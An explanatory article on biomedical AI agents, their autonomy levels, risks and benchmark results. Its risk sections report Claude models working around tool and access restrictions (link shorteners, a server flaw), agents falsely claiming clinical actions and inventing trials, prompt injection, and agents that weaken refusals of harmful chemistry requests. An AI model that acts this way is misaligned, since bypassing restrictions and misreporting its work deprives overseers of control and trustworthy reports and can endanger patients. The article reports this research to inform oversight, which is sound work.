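# Overseeing AI Agents in Biomedical Research and Clinical Care

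## What is a biomedical AI agent, and what does overseeing one mean?

A biomedical AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal in medicine or biology by planning several steps, using software or equipment to carry them out, and acting on the results with some independence. These agents phone patients at home, suggest changes to their medicines, analyse genetic data and design laboratory experiments. Each runs on a large general-purpose model called a foundation model, usually a language model such as Claude or GPT, which often comes from a different company than the agent. Overseeing an agent means deciding what it may do, checking what it does, stopping it when it goes wrong and taking responsibility for the results. Different people and organisations do these jobs, from the doctor who signs a prescription to the regulator that allows a product onto the market.

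### How an agent works

For most of the past decade, medical AI meant prediction models. A hospital gives the model a scan or a set of blood results, and the model produces a label or a risk score, such as a 12% chance that the patient will return within a month. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as mapping an input directly to an output for one predefined task. A chatbot can answer a far wider range of questions, but it also stops after answering, and a person decides what to do with the text.

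An AI agent keeps working toward a goal over time. *Artificial intelligence in nutritional oncology* uses the example of a cancer patient. A conventional model assesses whether the patient is malnourished, while an agent aims to keep the patient well nourished throughout treatment. To do this, the agent has to check weights and laboratory results, work out what to change, and then check again. Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), uses an analogy: "a carpenter without tools is just a carpenter who can talk."

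Biomni, the research agent that Leskovec and colleagues built for biologists, shows the working cycle in some detail. In the account that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Biomni*, give, it runs like this:

1. A scientist types a goal in ordinary language and attaches any data.
2. A language model picks out the tools, databases and software that suit the goal, which spares the main model from wading through the whole catalogue.
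3. The main model writes a numbered plan.
4. It turns the next step of the plan into a short program. This is a tool call, a request to outside software such as a database or a statistics package. The model only writes the request; ordinary software runs it.
5. The result comes back as text and joins the record of everything so far, which serves as the agent's memory.
6. The model compares the result with the plan, revises the plan if it needs to, and returns to step 4 until it has an answer to report.

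Tasks in Huang and colleagues' tests took between 6 and 24 steps on average. According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, a newsletter account of the system, a second copy of the model judges each intermediate output and can make the agent repeat a step.

In one case, a researcher gave Biomni 458 spreadsheets of glucose and temperature readings from wearable sensors on 30 people and asked whether they held any meaningful patterns in body heat. In a ten-step analysis, Biomni inferred mealtimes from spikes in blood sugar, extracted the temperature readings before and after each meal, adjusted for differences between people, and reported that temperature rose by an average of 2.19 °C after eating. Stanford University says that what appears to be the same job took Biomni 40 minutes, and Leskovec estimates that it would take a person 60 hours or more.

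The individual results, though, ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 15.56 °C, and Huang and colleagues take the spread as a sign of differing metabolisms. The sensors sat on the skin, so a coat or a duvet seems a likelier cause of a 15 °C rise than lunch. Someone who knows physiology would catch this quickly, but only by checking the steps and numbers behind the average. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, argues more generally that evaluators have to examine an agent's whole path of decisions and actions, because a single output no longer tells them enough.

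### An agent for the clinic

Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, requires many small changes to drugs and diet between visits, and nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist to make them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder, is therefore paying several teams to build follow-up agents under a programme called ADVOCATE. ARPA-H says the planned agent would connect to the patient's records, help to schedule appointments, give advice on diet and physical therapy, write and modify prescriptions, and recommend when a human should step in. The agent would follow the same cycle as Biomni. Its goal is a stable patient, its tools are the health record and the booking and prescribing systems, and the results it reads include what the patient reports on the next call.

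The teams differ in how much they leave to the language model. At Updoc, one of the companies, the model talks to the patient, but clinician-written rules check every action it proposes against approved protocols before it is carried out. A team at Stanford is building a supervisory agent, a separate AI system that monitors the clinical ones. These systems are all still in development.

Follow-up systems with narrower jobs already phone patients. In the feasibility study *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure*, a hospital used an automated telephone system to follow up 86 outpatients every week. HealthDay's *Voice Based AI Enables Collection of BP Measurements at Home* reports that McKay Crowley of Guidehealth and colleagues had a voice agent contact 2,000 patients for blood-pressure readings, which went into the health record for a clinician to review. Updoc's product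 goes further, automating medication changes and follow-up tests under a physician's oversight. Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* lists four US health systems that are deploying it, including the Cleveland Clinic and Stanford Health Care.

### Two agents for the laboratory

Biomni can use 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases for work ranging from genetics to drug repurposing. More than 15,000 scientists used it in its first nine months, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026), and the startup Phylo now runs it. It designs experiments as well as analysing data. In one test, a scientist followed its protocol exactly to insert a piece of genetic material into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. Sequencing of two bacterial colonies showed the intended result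 in both.

CRISPR-GPT has a narrower purpose, helping researchers with CRISPR gene editing, in which a protein acts on DNA at a spot that a short "guide" molecule specifies. In *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided this work into 22 tasks, such as choosing the editing system, designing the guide, predicting cuts in the wrong place and analysing the sequencing data afterwards. A planner breaks the user's request into a chain of these tasks, and a task executor works through them in order. A tool provider connects the system to literature search and to established programs such as Primer3, which designs the short DNA strands needed to check the edits. A junior researcher who was new to gene editing used the system to switch off four genes in lung cancer cells at the first attempt, with an editing efficiency of about 80%.

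People did the bench work in both of these experiments, but other agents have run experiments themselves. Qu and colleagues cite a chemistry system that improved a palladium-catalysed reaction by running automated experiments.

### What makes an agent a specialist

These specialized agents run on general-purpose models. CRISPR-GPT's main components use OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Biomni, as published, uses a version of Anthropic's Claude. Their specialization comes mostly from what their builders put around the model.

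What a biomedical agent can do depends heavily on its tools and data. General models that can call tools often do badly in biomedicine. *BioTool* (2026) attributes this to training examples that contain very few biomedical tools and to scientific databases that accept only queries in a strict format. To equip Biomni, Huang and colleagues had a language model go through 100 recent papers in each of 25 branches of biology and list the tasks, software and databases that the research relied on. Human experts then cut the list down and checked every tool against a test case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on recent papers may have left out older methods that are still useful.

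Instructions also affect what an agent does. CRISPR-GPT's planner follows guidelines written by gene-editing experts and a table showing which tasks depend on which. Some builders also train the model further. Qu and colleagues turned 11 years of messages from a public CRISPR discussion group into more than 3,000 questions and answers, then trained a small open model on them. The model beat the version without this training by 8% on basic questions and by about 20% on real research problems. CRISPR-GPT uses it for a second opinion.

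The labels given to biomedical agents can be misleading. Huang and colleagues call Biomni "general-purpose", meaning that it works across biomedicine, but it is a specialist compared with models that also handle tasks outside the field. Stanford University describes it as "specifically trained in biomedical sciences", although Huang and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning it for the tasks and list training a biomedical reasoning model as future work.

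### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment to the levels carmakers use for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The last column below applies these levels to an imagined follow-up agent for heart failure.

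| User's role | How the work divides | The follow-up agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | A nurse asks for a summary of a patient's weight and blood pressure |
| Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks; the user can take over at any time | The agent phones some patients and the nurse phones the rest |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent plans a month of follow-up and asks the cardiologist which drug to raise first |
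| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | The agent calls and books alone, but a doctor signs every change of dose |
| Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can read logs and shut it down | The agent changes doses, and the doctor can look at the log |

Other scales, including one from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), divide the range differently, so a level number means little unless the scale is named. Scales can also use the same word for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one with "AI as a consultant" at level 2, where the AI gives the advice, and another with "user as a consultant" at level 3, where the human does.

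Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* takes the same view of clinical systems, and adds that risk does not necessarily rise with autonomy, since it also depends on how vulnerable the patient is and whether anyone can undo the action. Separating autonomy from capability is useful to an overseer because a hospital has little control over how capable next year's models will be, but it can decide which actions require a signature first.

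People in the field commonly use two phrases for that decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches or samples the actions and can step in, but the agent does not wait for approval. Feng and colleagues' approver is in the loop, at least for the actions that need a signature. Their observer is only roughly on the loop, because the observer's only control is an emergency off switch, whereas a person on the loop can usually correct the agent as well. Biomni allows such correction by letting a scientist review the plan, follow each step and intervene at any point.

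A single agent can work under both arrangements. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes sorting a kidney-care agent's actions by risk into those that run automatically, such as spotting a missing test, those that a clinician must confirm, and those that the agent must pass to a human. CRISPR-GPT lets the user choose the arrangement. Its Meta mode, for beginners, follows a fixed sequence and consults the user at every step. In Auto mode, the planner builds its own sequence, and what Qu and colleagues call the user-proxy agent can answer the system's questions on the user's behalf, while the user monitors and corrects. A record of such a session could show a decision at every step even though a language model made most of them, so an auditor would need to know whether the user or the model gave each answer.

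### The loose use of "agentic"

Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one of four features: repeated steps that build on each other, tool calls that the system chooses as it goes, a memory of the task, or several modules that divide the work. HKUST SmartX Lab's *The Next Paradigm in Medical AI* uses a much stricter definition, under which an agent must keep track of its task, choose actions based on what it has just observed, and adjust after each one. A program that queries a drug database once before answering could count as an agent under the first definition but would not under the second.

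Vendors have an obvious reason to prefer the looser reading of "agent". For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025. They found no shared meaning of the word and near-total human oversight of the systems in use. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* likewise describes current deployments as substantially human-supervised. So many products sold as agents act only with approval, and a buyer learns more by asking which tool calls take effect before anyone has seen them than from the label.

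### Who oversees what

Handing a task to an agent does not hand over responsibility for it. The health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected to remain responsible for watching the systems and dealing with the consequences. Around them stand several other overseers:

- Device regulators decide whether a product may go on the market as a medical device, a legal category that covers software for diagnosis, treatment or prevention. In the US this is the FDA, and the developers of ADVOCATE's clinical agents must apply to it within 24 months of receiving their contracts.
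- State licensing bodies in the US decide who may practise medicine, nursing or pharmacy, which gives them a stake in any agent that takes over work the law reserves for licensed people.
- Hospitals choose which agents to install, which actions need a clinician's approval and when to switch an agent off. Some also test them: the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) leads a group with five health systems that will assess clinical AI tools in everyday care.
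- Research institutions answer for the experiments in their laboratories, including those that an agent designed. James Zou of Stanford, in an interview with Armitage (2026), in *Agentic AI in biomedical research*, advises that human experts verify what agents find and test it in a real laboratory.
- Model developers, and the teams that build agents on their models, set limits inside the software. CRISPR-GPT, for example, stops with an error message if a request involves dangerous viruses or human germline cells, whose edited genes would pass to later generations.

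## How do the risks of specialist agents differ from those of general-purpose language models?

An agent has the faults of the language model inside it. The model can invent facts, serve some groups of patients worse than others and expose private data, whether it is answering a question or managing a month of follow-up calls. An agent adds risk because it can act on these errors. It may order a drug based on its own wrong answer, then record the order where staff and other software will rely on it.

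### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have observed some of these risks in medical agents and inferred others from different systems. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in a systematic review of 58 sources. Twelve examined medical systems with agentic features, such as a decision-support agent for cancer treatment and a simulated hospital run by agents. Another 24 examined related technology, including chatbots and prediction models, and the remaining 22 were legal, ethical or policy works.

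Li and colleagues concluded from the first group that four features may amplify risk: carrying out many steps, using outside tools, keeping a persistent memory, and coordinating several agents. They say they extrapolated some of their conclusions about autonomous agents from adjacent systems. Even the group of 12 is loosely defined, because a system needed only one agentic feature to qualify. The search ended in June 2025.

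Two studies from November 2026 provide more direct tests. Both build on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks on a simulated health record with 100 de-identified patients. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, made the agents' tools malfunction and observed how the agents responded. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs, planted one clinical error in each, and tested whether AI judges noticed. Because the errors were planted, Ghafouri's results show which errors a judge can catch but don't measure how often agents make them. Neither study put real patients at risk. The two share most of their tasks, so their results are not fully independent.

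### Errors that carry from step to step

A follow-up agent might retrieve a patient's potassium result from March when it needs this morning's. It might then calculate a supplement dose from the old result, order the supplement, tell the patient to collect it, and book the next blood test for a month later. Even if the agent carries out every step after the first perfectly, the patient could end up with too much potassium, which can stop the heart.

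An agent has more chances to make a mistake of this kind in a longer chain of steps. If a task needs *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Biomni's test tasks averaged between 6 and 24 steps, so 20 is a realistic length. Over 20 steps, a 99% success rate per step gives the whole task about an 82% chance of success, and a 95% rate gives it about a 36% chance.

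The formula assumes that every step has to succeed, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents do recover from obvious errors, such as a program crash, but they are much less likely to notice a plausible number from the wrong date. Real errors also cluster. An agent that has opened the wrong patient's record, for example, may get all of its later steps wrong. For a given error rate per step, clustering leaves more runs without any errors but puts more errors in the remaining runs. A checker built on the same model may also share the agent's original misunderstanding.

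Checking between steps changes the result considerably. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that a checker catches a fixed share of errors as they happen and that the agent gets a step right once the checker flags it.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps, no checks | Checks catch half the errors | Checks catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |

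False alarms compound in the same way. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of good steps would interrupt about 64% of error-free 20-step runs.

Zhan and colleagues tested how agents that use health records cope with faults in their tools. They introduced six kinds of fault, including outdated data, data from another patient, and lost replies. When a fault was introduced into a task that an agent could otherwise complete, the agent failed in 32% to 68% of tests, depending on the model. These were small open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the best commercial models might well do better.

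Zhan and colleagues then added MedGuard, a layer of software between the agent and its tools. It checks that data are current and belong to the right patient, and it confirms whether an order went through. They counted a task as a safe success if the agent gave the correct answer, made the required change to the record and made no forbidden changes. With MedGuard, the rate of safe success on the same tasks rose by 14 to 47 percentage points.

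The average improved, but MedGuard made some results worse. With MedGuard, one Llama model left the record in a forbidden state in 174 of 202 tests that required an action, up from 125 without it. On another set of tasks, a Qwen model's forbidden states fell from 12 to none, but it also completed fewer tasks, 297 out of 732 instead of 481. A hospital that counted only unsafe changes would have judged this a success. MedGuard had replaced specific error messages with generic ones, and the agent kept repeating the same invalid request.

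A check also has to cover the steps the agent takes. In 38 of Ghafouri's altered runs, the agent skipped the blood test that should come before an order but still reached the same final answer. MedAgentBench's own grading program passed all 38. AI judges that saw only the final answer could not tell hidden errors like these from correct work, but judges that saw each action and the record's responses usually could.

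### Actions that no one can undo

A hospital can correct a wrong entry in a record, but it cannot take back a dose the patient has swallowed. Laboratory mistakes can also be irreversible, since a robot that adds the wrong reagent to a biopsy may use up the only sample.

Lost confirmations show how an ordinary computer fault becomes a clinical one. An agent sends an order, the record system accepts it, and the reply never arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the order failed, and sending it again may create a second one. Zhan and colleagues simulated this situation 60 times for each model. One Qwen model created duplicates in 51 of the 60 tests when it followed a simple rule to retry. It made 5 duplicates without the rule and none with MedGuard, which checks for the first order before sending another.

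That remedy depends on the record being up to date. When Zhan and colleagues delayed the first order's appearance in the record, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 tests. Hospital systems do not always show new entries immediately, so an agent may need to wait or ask a person before repeating any important action.

An agent's failure to act can also have irreversible consequences. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that, in tests, agents that talk to patients sometimes claimed to have taken a clinical action when they had made no tool call. A patient who believes the agent has already told her doctor about her chest pain may not call anyone else.

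One proposed response is to treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports proposals to make agents' actions reversible where possible and to require human approval for critical ones. The paper reviewed 21 articles, eight of which were themselves reviews.

### Broad permission to read and change records

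A chatbot receives what its user pastes into it, whereas an agent that manages hundreds of patients needs access to all of their records. One wrong patient number can then send an otherwise correct order to the wrong person. Ghafouri planted 60 such errors, and in half of them the agent's final answer stayed the same, so a clinician who read only the closing summary would have seen nothing wrong. Broad access also means that a mistake or an intruder can expose more private data.

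Hospitals can limit what an agent may touch, and a later section describes how they do it. Such limits assume that the agent will stay inside them, and general-purpose agents sometimes do not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four types of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
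- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS reports in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case." Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

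These cases are relevant because some biomedical agents, including Biomni as published, run on Claude, although none of the cases involved a medical agent. In the link-shortening case, which is closest to a hospital's situation, Anthropic had restricted a tool and the model found a route that the restriction did not cover. Anthropic's report gives examples but no rate, so it is evidence that agents sometimes work around restrictions, but it can't be used to estimate how often a clinical agent would.

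### Memory that keeps a mistake

A chatbot's error may disappear when the conversation ends. Many agents keep notes between sessions so that, for example, a patient with heart failure doesn't have to explain her history every week. A false note then affects each later decision until someone corrects it.

When agents share a memory, one agent's mistake can spread to others. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a typical design in which one agent extracts and stores facts about a patient so that a second can look up a symptom without rereading the original text. This saves time but removes a chance to catch the first agent's mistakes. If the first agent misses a penicillin allergy, the second will find no record of it and have no reason to open the old letter that mentions it.

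The health record also works as a memory. If an agent records that it has completed a referral when it has not, staff and other agents will assume the entry is true.

The evidence on errors in an agent's memory is mostly indirect. Li and colleagues' 12 sources on agentic systems link memory mainly to loss of privacy. The way the memory works implies that a stored error would persist, but it is still unclear how often this happens in care or how long the errors last.

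### Text that the agent takes as an instruction

Language models receive both instructions and data as text, and they do not reliably separate the two. An agent that reads referral letters, patients' messages and scanned documents may therefore treat a sentence in one of them as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone plants the sentence deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. For example, if one doctor wrote "double the dose at the next visit" to another a year ago, an agent preparing for today's visit could mistake the note for a current order.

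General chatbots also have this weakness, but an agent with prescribing tools could act on the misreading. Agents that exchange messages must also be able to identify the sender. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* cites a security analysis that identified prompt injection and the impersonation of one agent by another as possible attacks on a common protocol for such messages. This kind of analysis shows a weakness in the design, but does not establish that anyone has harmed a patient through it.

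### One fault across many patients

A nurse who mishears blood-pressure readings affects the patients on that day's list. If a voice agent like the one that phoned 2,000 people for their readings had the same flaw, it could affect all of them before anyone compared the results. Colleagues often catch each other's errors because different people make different ones, but copies of one agent make the same error in the same circumstances at every hospital that uses it.

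The best-known medical example is a prediction model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, sold the model, and hospitals adopted it widely before independent researchers had tested it properly. Their studies, published in 2021 and 2024, found that it had limited ability to pick out patients with sepsis and raised many false alerts. Li and colleagues include it among their cases but class it as a neighbouring technology with little autonomy, because it only produced warnings. Clinicians could ignore a poor warning, and many presumably did, but an agent that ordered antibiotics based on the same score would have removed that protection.

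### Teams of agents

Many biomedical systems divide work among several agents. One might reconcile a patient's medicines, another arrange appointments, and a third write to the patient. Xie and colleagues found that reviewers worry about errors that cascade from one agent to the next, and about the difficulty of tracing the cause when each agent acted reasonably on what it received.

There is now some experimental evidence on how teams of agents behave, though it comes from outside patient care. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model, using two software tasks and ten consulting tasks. In one of the software tasks, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, using synthetic records.

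The agents had to choose between two goals that no program could meet together: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal required treating at least 27 of them. That brings the average cost to $1,445, even if every other patient is discharged.

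A team of one manager and eight programmers made worse choices for patients than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and about 5 points or less for two other models. On the second software task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore does little to predict how a team will behave on another.

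Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams kept to their own modules. They ran the finished program from end to end less often than single agents did, so they noticed missed sepsis cases less often. When they did notice them, they were less likely to try to fix them. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between a single agent and a team on the sepsis task, and a smaller share on the news task.

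In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. A similar document combined with an ethics lead worked best in the consulting tasks. Having the agents review one another's work did not restore the single agent's standard, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models.

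All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family, and none of the agents treated patients. But a similar failure could happen in clinical care if the agent that reconciles medicines and the agent that prescribes them each left it to the other to check kidney function. Until there is better evidence, giving one agent, or preferably one person, responsibility for the patient's whole treatment seems a sensible precaution.

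### Does specialisation make an agent safer?

A specialist agent can be narrow, expert or both. CRISPR-GPT is fairly narrow, with 22 defined tasks, while Biomni has expert tools for most of biology. The safety argument for specialisation depends mainly on narrowness. An agent whose only tool adjusts one heart drug within set limits cannot cancel an operation or email a record to the wrong address. Testers can also work through most of the situations it is expected to meet, which nobody can do for a general assistant. The limits have to be built into the tools, because an instruction to discuss only heart failure does not remove the agent's access to the rest of the patient's record.

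Specialist training can also reduce errors. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a healthcare model whose base version often chose the right clinical action on MedAgentBench but entered it in the record with a missing field or a wrong code. Further rounds of work, mostly training on examples of correct entries, raised its success rate from 84.7% to 97.3%, although one round only repaired the test's configuration. The released version, which also had to maintain its performance on other tests, scored 94.0%, only 0.3 percentage points above the best general model's 93.7%.

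*A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports larger gains, including a rise from 30.3% to 87.2% in the accuracy of cancer-treatment decisions. But the reviewers prioritized studies that reported an improvement over single agents, so their figures probably overstate the benefits of specialist designs.

A specialist agent's tools can add risk because a connection to a prescribing system can turn a misunderstood dose into a prescription. Ghafouri's scale of potential harm puts a tenfold overdose of potassium or magnesium in the highest class, alongside permanent injury and death. Better tools make failures less likely but more serious, and whether they reduce the overall risk depends on the tool.

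Expert language can also make errors harder to question. The agents in *PatientAgentBench* told patients to pause metformin, a diabetes drug, or stop taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, without advising them to confirm this with a clinician. Some made up clinical trials and gave them false reference numbers from PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Patients have little chance of recognizing such errors, and clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

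Medical training also does not guarantee better judgement about safety. Ghafouri's AI judges included Google's Gemma 3 and MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with additional medical training. MedGemma did worse overall and was the only one of the six judges to miss dangerous overdoses. The test contained only nine of these, too few to conclude much about medical models in general, but the result is a reason not to choose a supervisor for its medical label alone.

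Narrow agents also have to handle patients who raise subjects outside the agent's task. A patient on a call about blood pressure may mention that she wants to die. *PatientAgentBench* lists failure to offer crisis resources among the shortcomings of patient-facing agents. An agent with a narrow task therefore needs to recognise a wide range of emergencies, even if it only passes them to a person.

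Specialisation can also weaken the general model's protections. Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and a company that builds an agent might assume that these refusals will carry over. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested this assumption in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* by sending 50 harmful chemistry requests to five science agents, including Biomni, and to the four underlying GPT models on their own.

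When requests were put plainly, the effect of running a model inside an agent varied with both the agent and the model. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests when it ran alone and on 24% when it ran inside Biomni. Another agent, DrugAgent, raised the figure by 70 percentage points. STELLA, also built for biomedical research, caused no increase with any of the four models, and none of the five agents caused an increase with GPT-6-Luna. When the researchers tried to overcome the refusals, some agents again complied more than the bare model and others complied less, and several of the increases were large.

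Lee and colleagues do not yet know which parts of the agents caused the changes. Their study covers only chemistry requests, but its practical consequence is broader, because a safety test of GPT or Claude does not show how an agent built on either model will behave. They recommend testing the assembled agent and retesting it whenever its builders change the model, the instructions, the tools or how these work together. A later section covers deliberate misuse.

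## What do tests and trials show about how well these agents perform?

Most evidence on clinical agents comes from simulations. In the newest ones, the best agents usually reach a sensible conclusion, but on long tasks they often leave out something a careful doctor would include. Very few studies have followed an agent that acted on real patients.

Fan and colleagues rank the evidence by how close it comes to everyday care, from fixed sets of questions up to prospective studies in working hospitals. They caution that even a study at the top level does not by itself show that a system is safe or effective. A later section covers the separate tests for research agents.

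### Examination questions

According to *AgentClinic*, the best language-model score on the US medical licensing examination, which tests medical knowledge, rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023. The pass mark is 60%, and human experts score 87%. These results are now dated, and such tests no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

Examination questions supply every fact the model needs, so they can't show whether an agent would have asked for those facts or could order the right blood test for the right person. The questions may also have been in the model's training data.

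### Simulated patients

In a simulated consultation, one language model plays the patient from a script and the model under test plays the doctor. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* describes a version with two more roles, one to supply test results and one to moderate. The doctor has up to 20 turns and must then name a diagnosis.

A correct diagnosis can follow a poor consultation, however. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, tested for this with 333 cases written by clinicians in Canada and China. The agent has 32 turns, including its tool calls, to question the patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must name the right disease, use every tool that the case requires, respect any limits on its actions and ask about every topic that the case's author marked as essential. A typical case has five required tools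 and four essential topics. These are some of the scores from September 2026:

| Model | Passed on everything | Correct diagnosis | Used every required tool | Essential topics raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9% | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
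| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.1% | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 91% on diagnosis alone. Its main weakness was skipping tests and other required steps. An agent that guesses a common disease, without ordering the test to confirm it, will usually be right but will sometimes treat the wrong illness. The DeepSeek model's diagnostic accuracy was 34.5 percentage points lower when it had to ask for the patient's details than when it received them all at once.

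The overall pass rates probably understate how good the consultations were. An agent gets no credit for a topic the patient brings up unprompted, although a sensible doctor would not ask about it again. The results could also depend on the small OpenAI model that plays every patient and judges which topics the agent raised, but the ranking of the agents stayed fairly stable when Fang and colleagues substituted other models.

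Some researchers use human actors instead. Fan and colleagues describe a randomised, double-blind study in which actors consulted by text with either primary care doctors or AMIE, a Google diagnostic system. AMIE received better ratings than the doctors on most aspects of the consultation. Actors respond more naturally than a language model does, but neither method involves real patients, so neither can show whether the advice would have made anyone better.

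### Simulated health records

An agent that manages follow-up must also find information in a health record and place orders. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), the simulated record used in the previous section's fault tests, was an early test of these skills. Two hospital doctors wrote its 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories. In one category, the agent looks up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, orders a supplement according to a dosing rule. The agent gets one attempt at each task, with a limit of eight rounds. A program compares its answers with reference answers and checks the contents of its orders against written rules.

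When the test appeared in January 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks, including 85% of those that only required looking up information and 54% of those that required an action. Scores have since passed 90%. The best general model in the *Cura 1T* comparison reached 93.7%. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a second version of the test, on which GPT-4.1 scored 91.0%, or 98.0% with a memory that adds an instruction after each failure. The 300 tasks follow ten templates, so a lesson from one failure can prevent several more. Part of the gain from adding memory may therefore reflect familiarity with this test.

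MedAgentBench also doesn't carry out the agent's orders. Its software checks that an order is in a readable format, returns a success message and leaves the record unchanged. This avoids restarting the simulation for each task, but it also means that agents don't have to deal with the results of their own actions.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor also from Stanford, removes this shortcut. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist to review a patient's record. They cover 21 specialties and take an average of 27 tool calls. The agent's orders change the simulated record, which grading software then inspects. Each task has several checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks, and the agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it.

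In one task on the PhysicianBench website, a patient whose adrenal glands make too little hormone reports worsening fatigue. The agent must find the current hydrocortisone dose and recent test results, judge whether the dose is adequate, propose a new one, refer the patient to a cardiologist, and write down what to do if the change doesn't help. Software checks that the referral exists, and a language model grades the reasoning against a rubric. In the session shown on the website, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints.

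In May 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first, completing 46.3% of tasks per attempt, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These results predate the GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 models. The scores understate how well the agents did much of the work, because an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each one would complete only about 46% of tasks.

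Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues compared the errors of the top two models. Both left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning more often than they reached a plainly wrong conclusion, which was uncommon. When they failed to act correctly, it was usually because they had written the right action in their notes but never placed the order.

The newest scores come from *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on raw hospital data, including scans, microscope slides and databases. It has 75 tasks in nine categories, each graded pass or fail. In the autumn 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57.3% of the tasks, up from 32.0% for Claude Opus 5, one model update earlier. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 50.7%.

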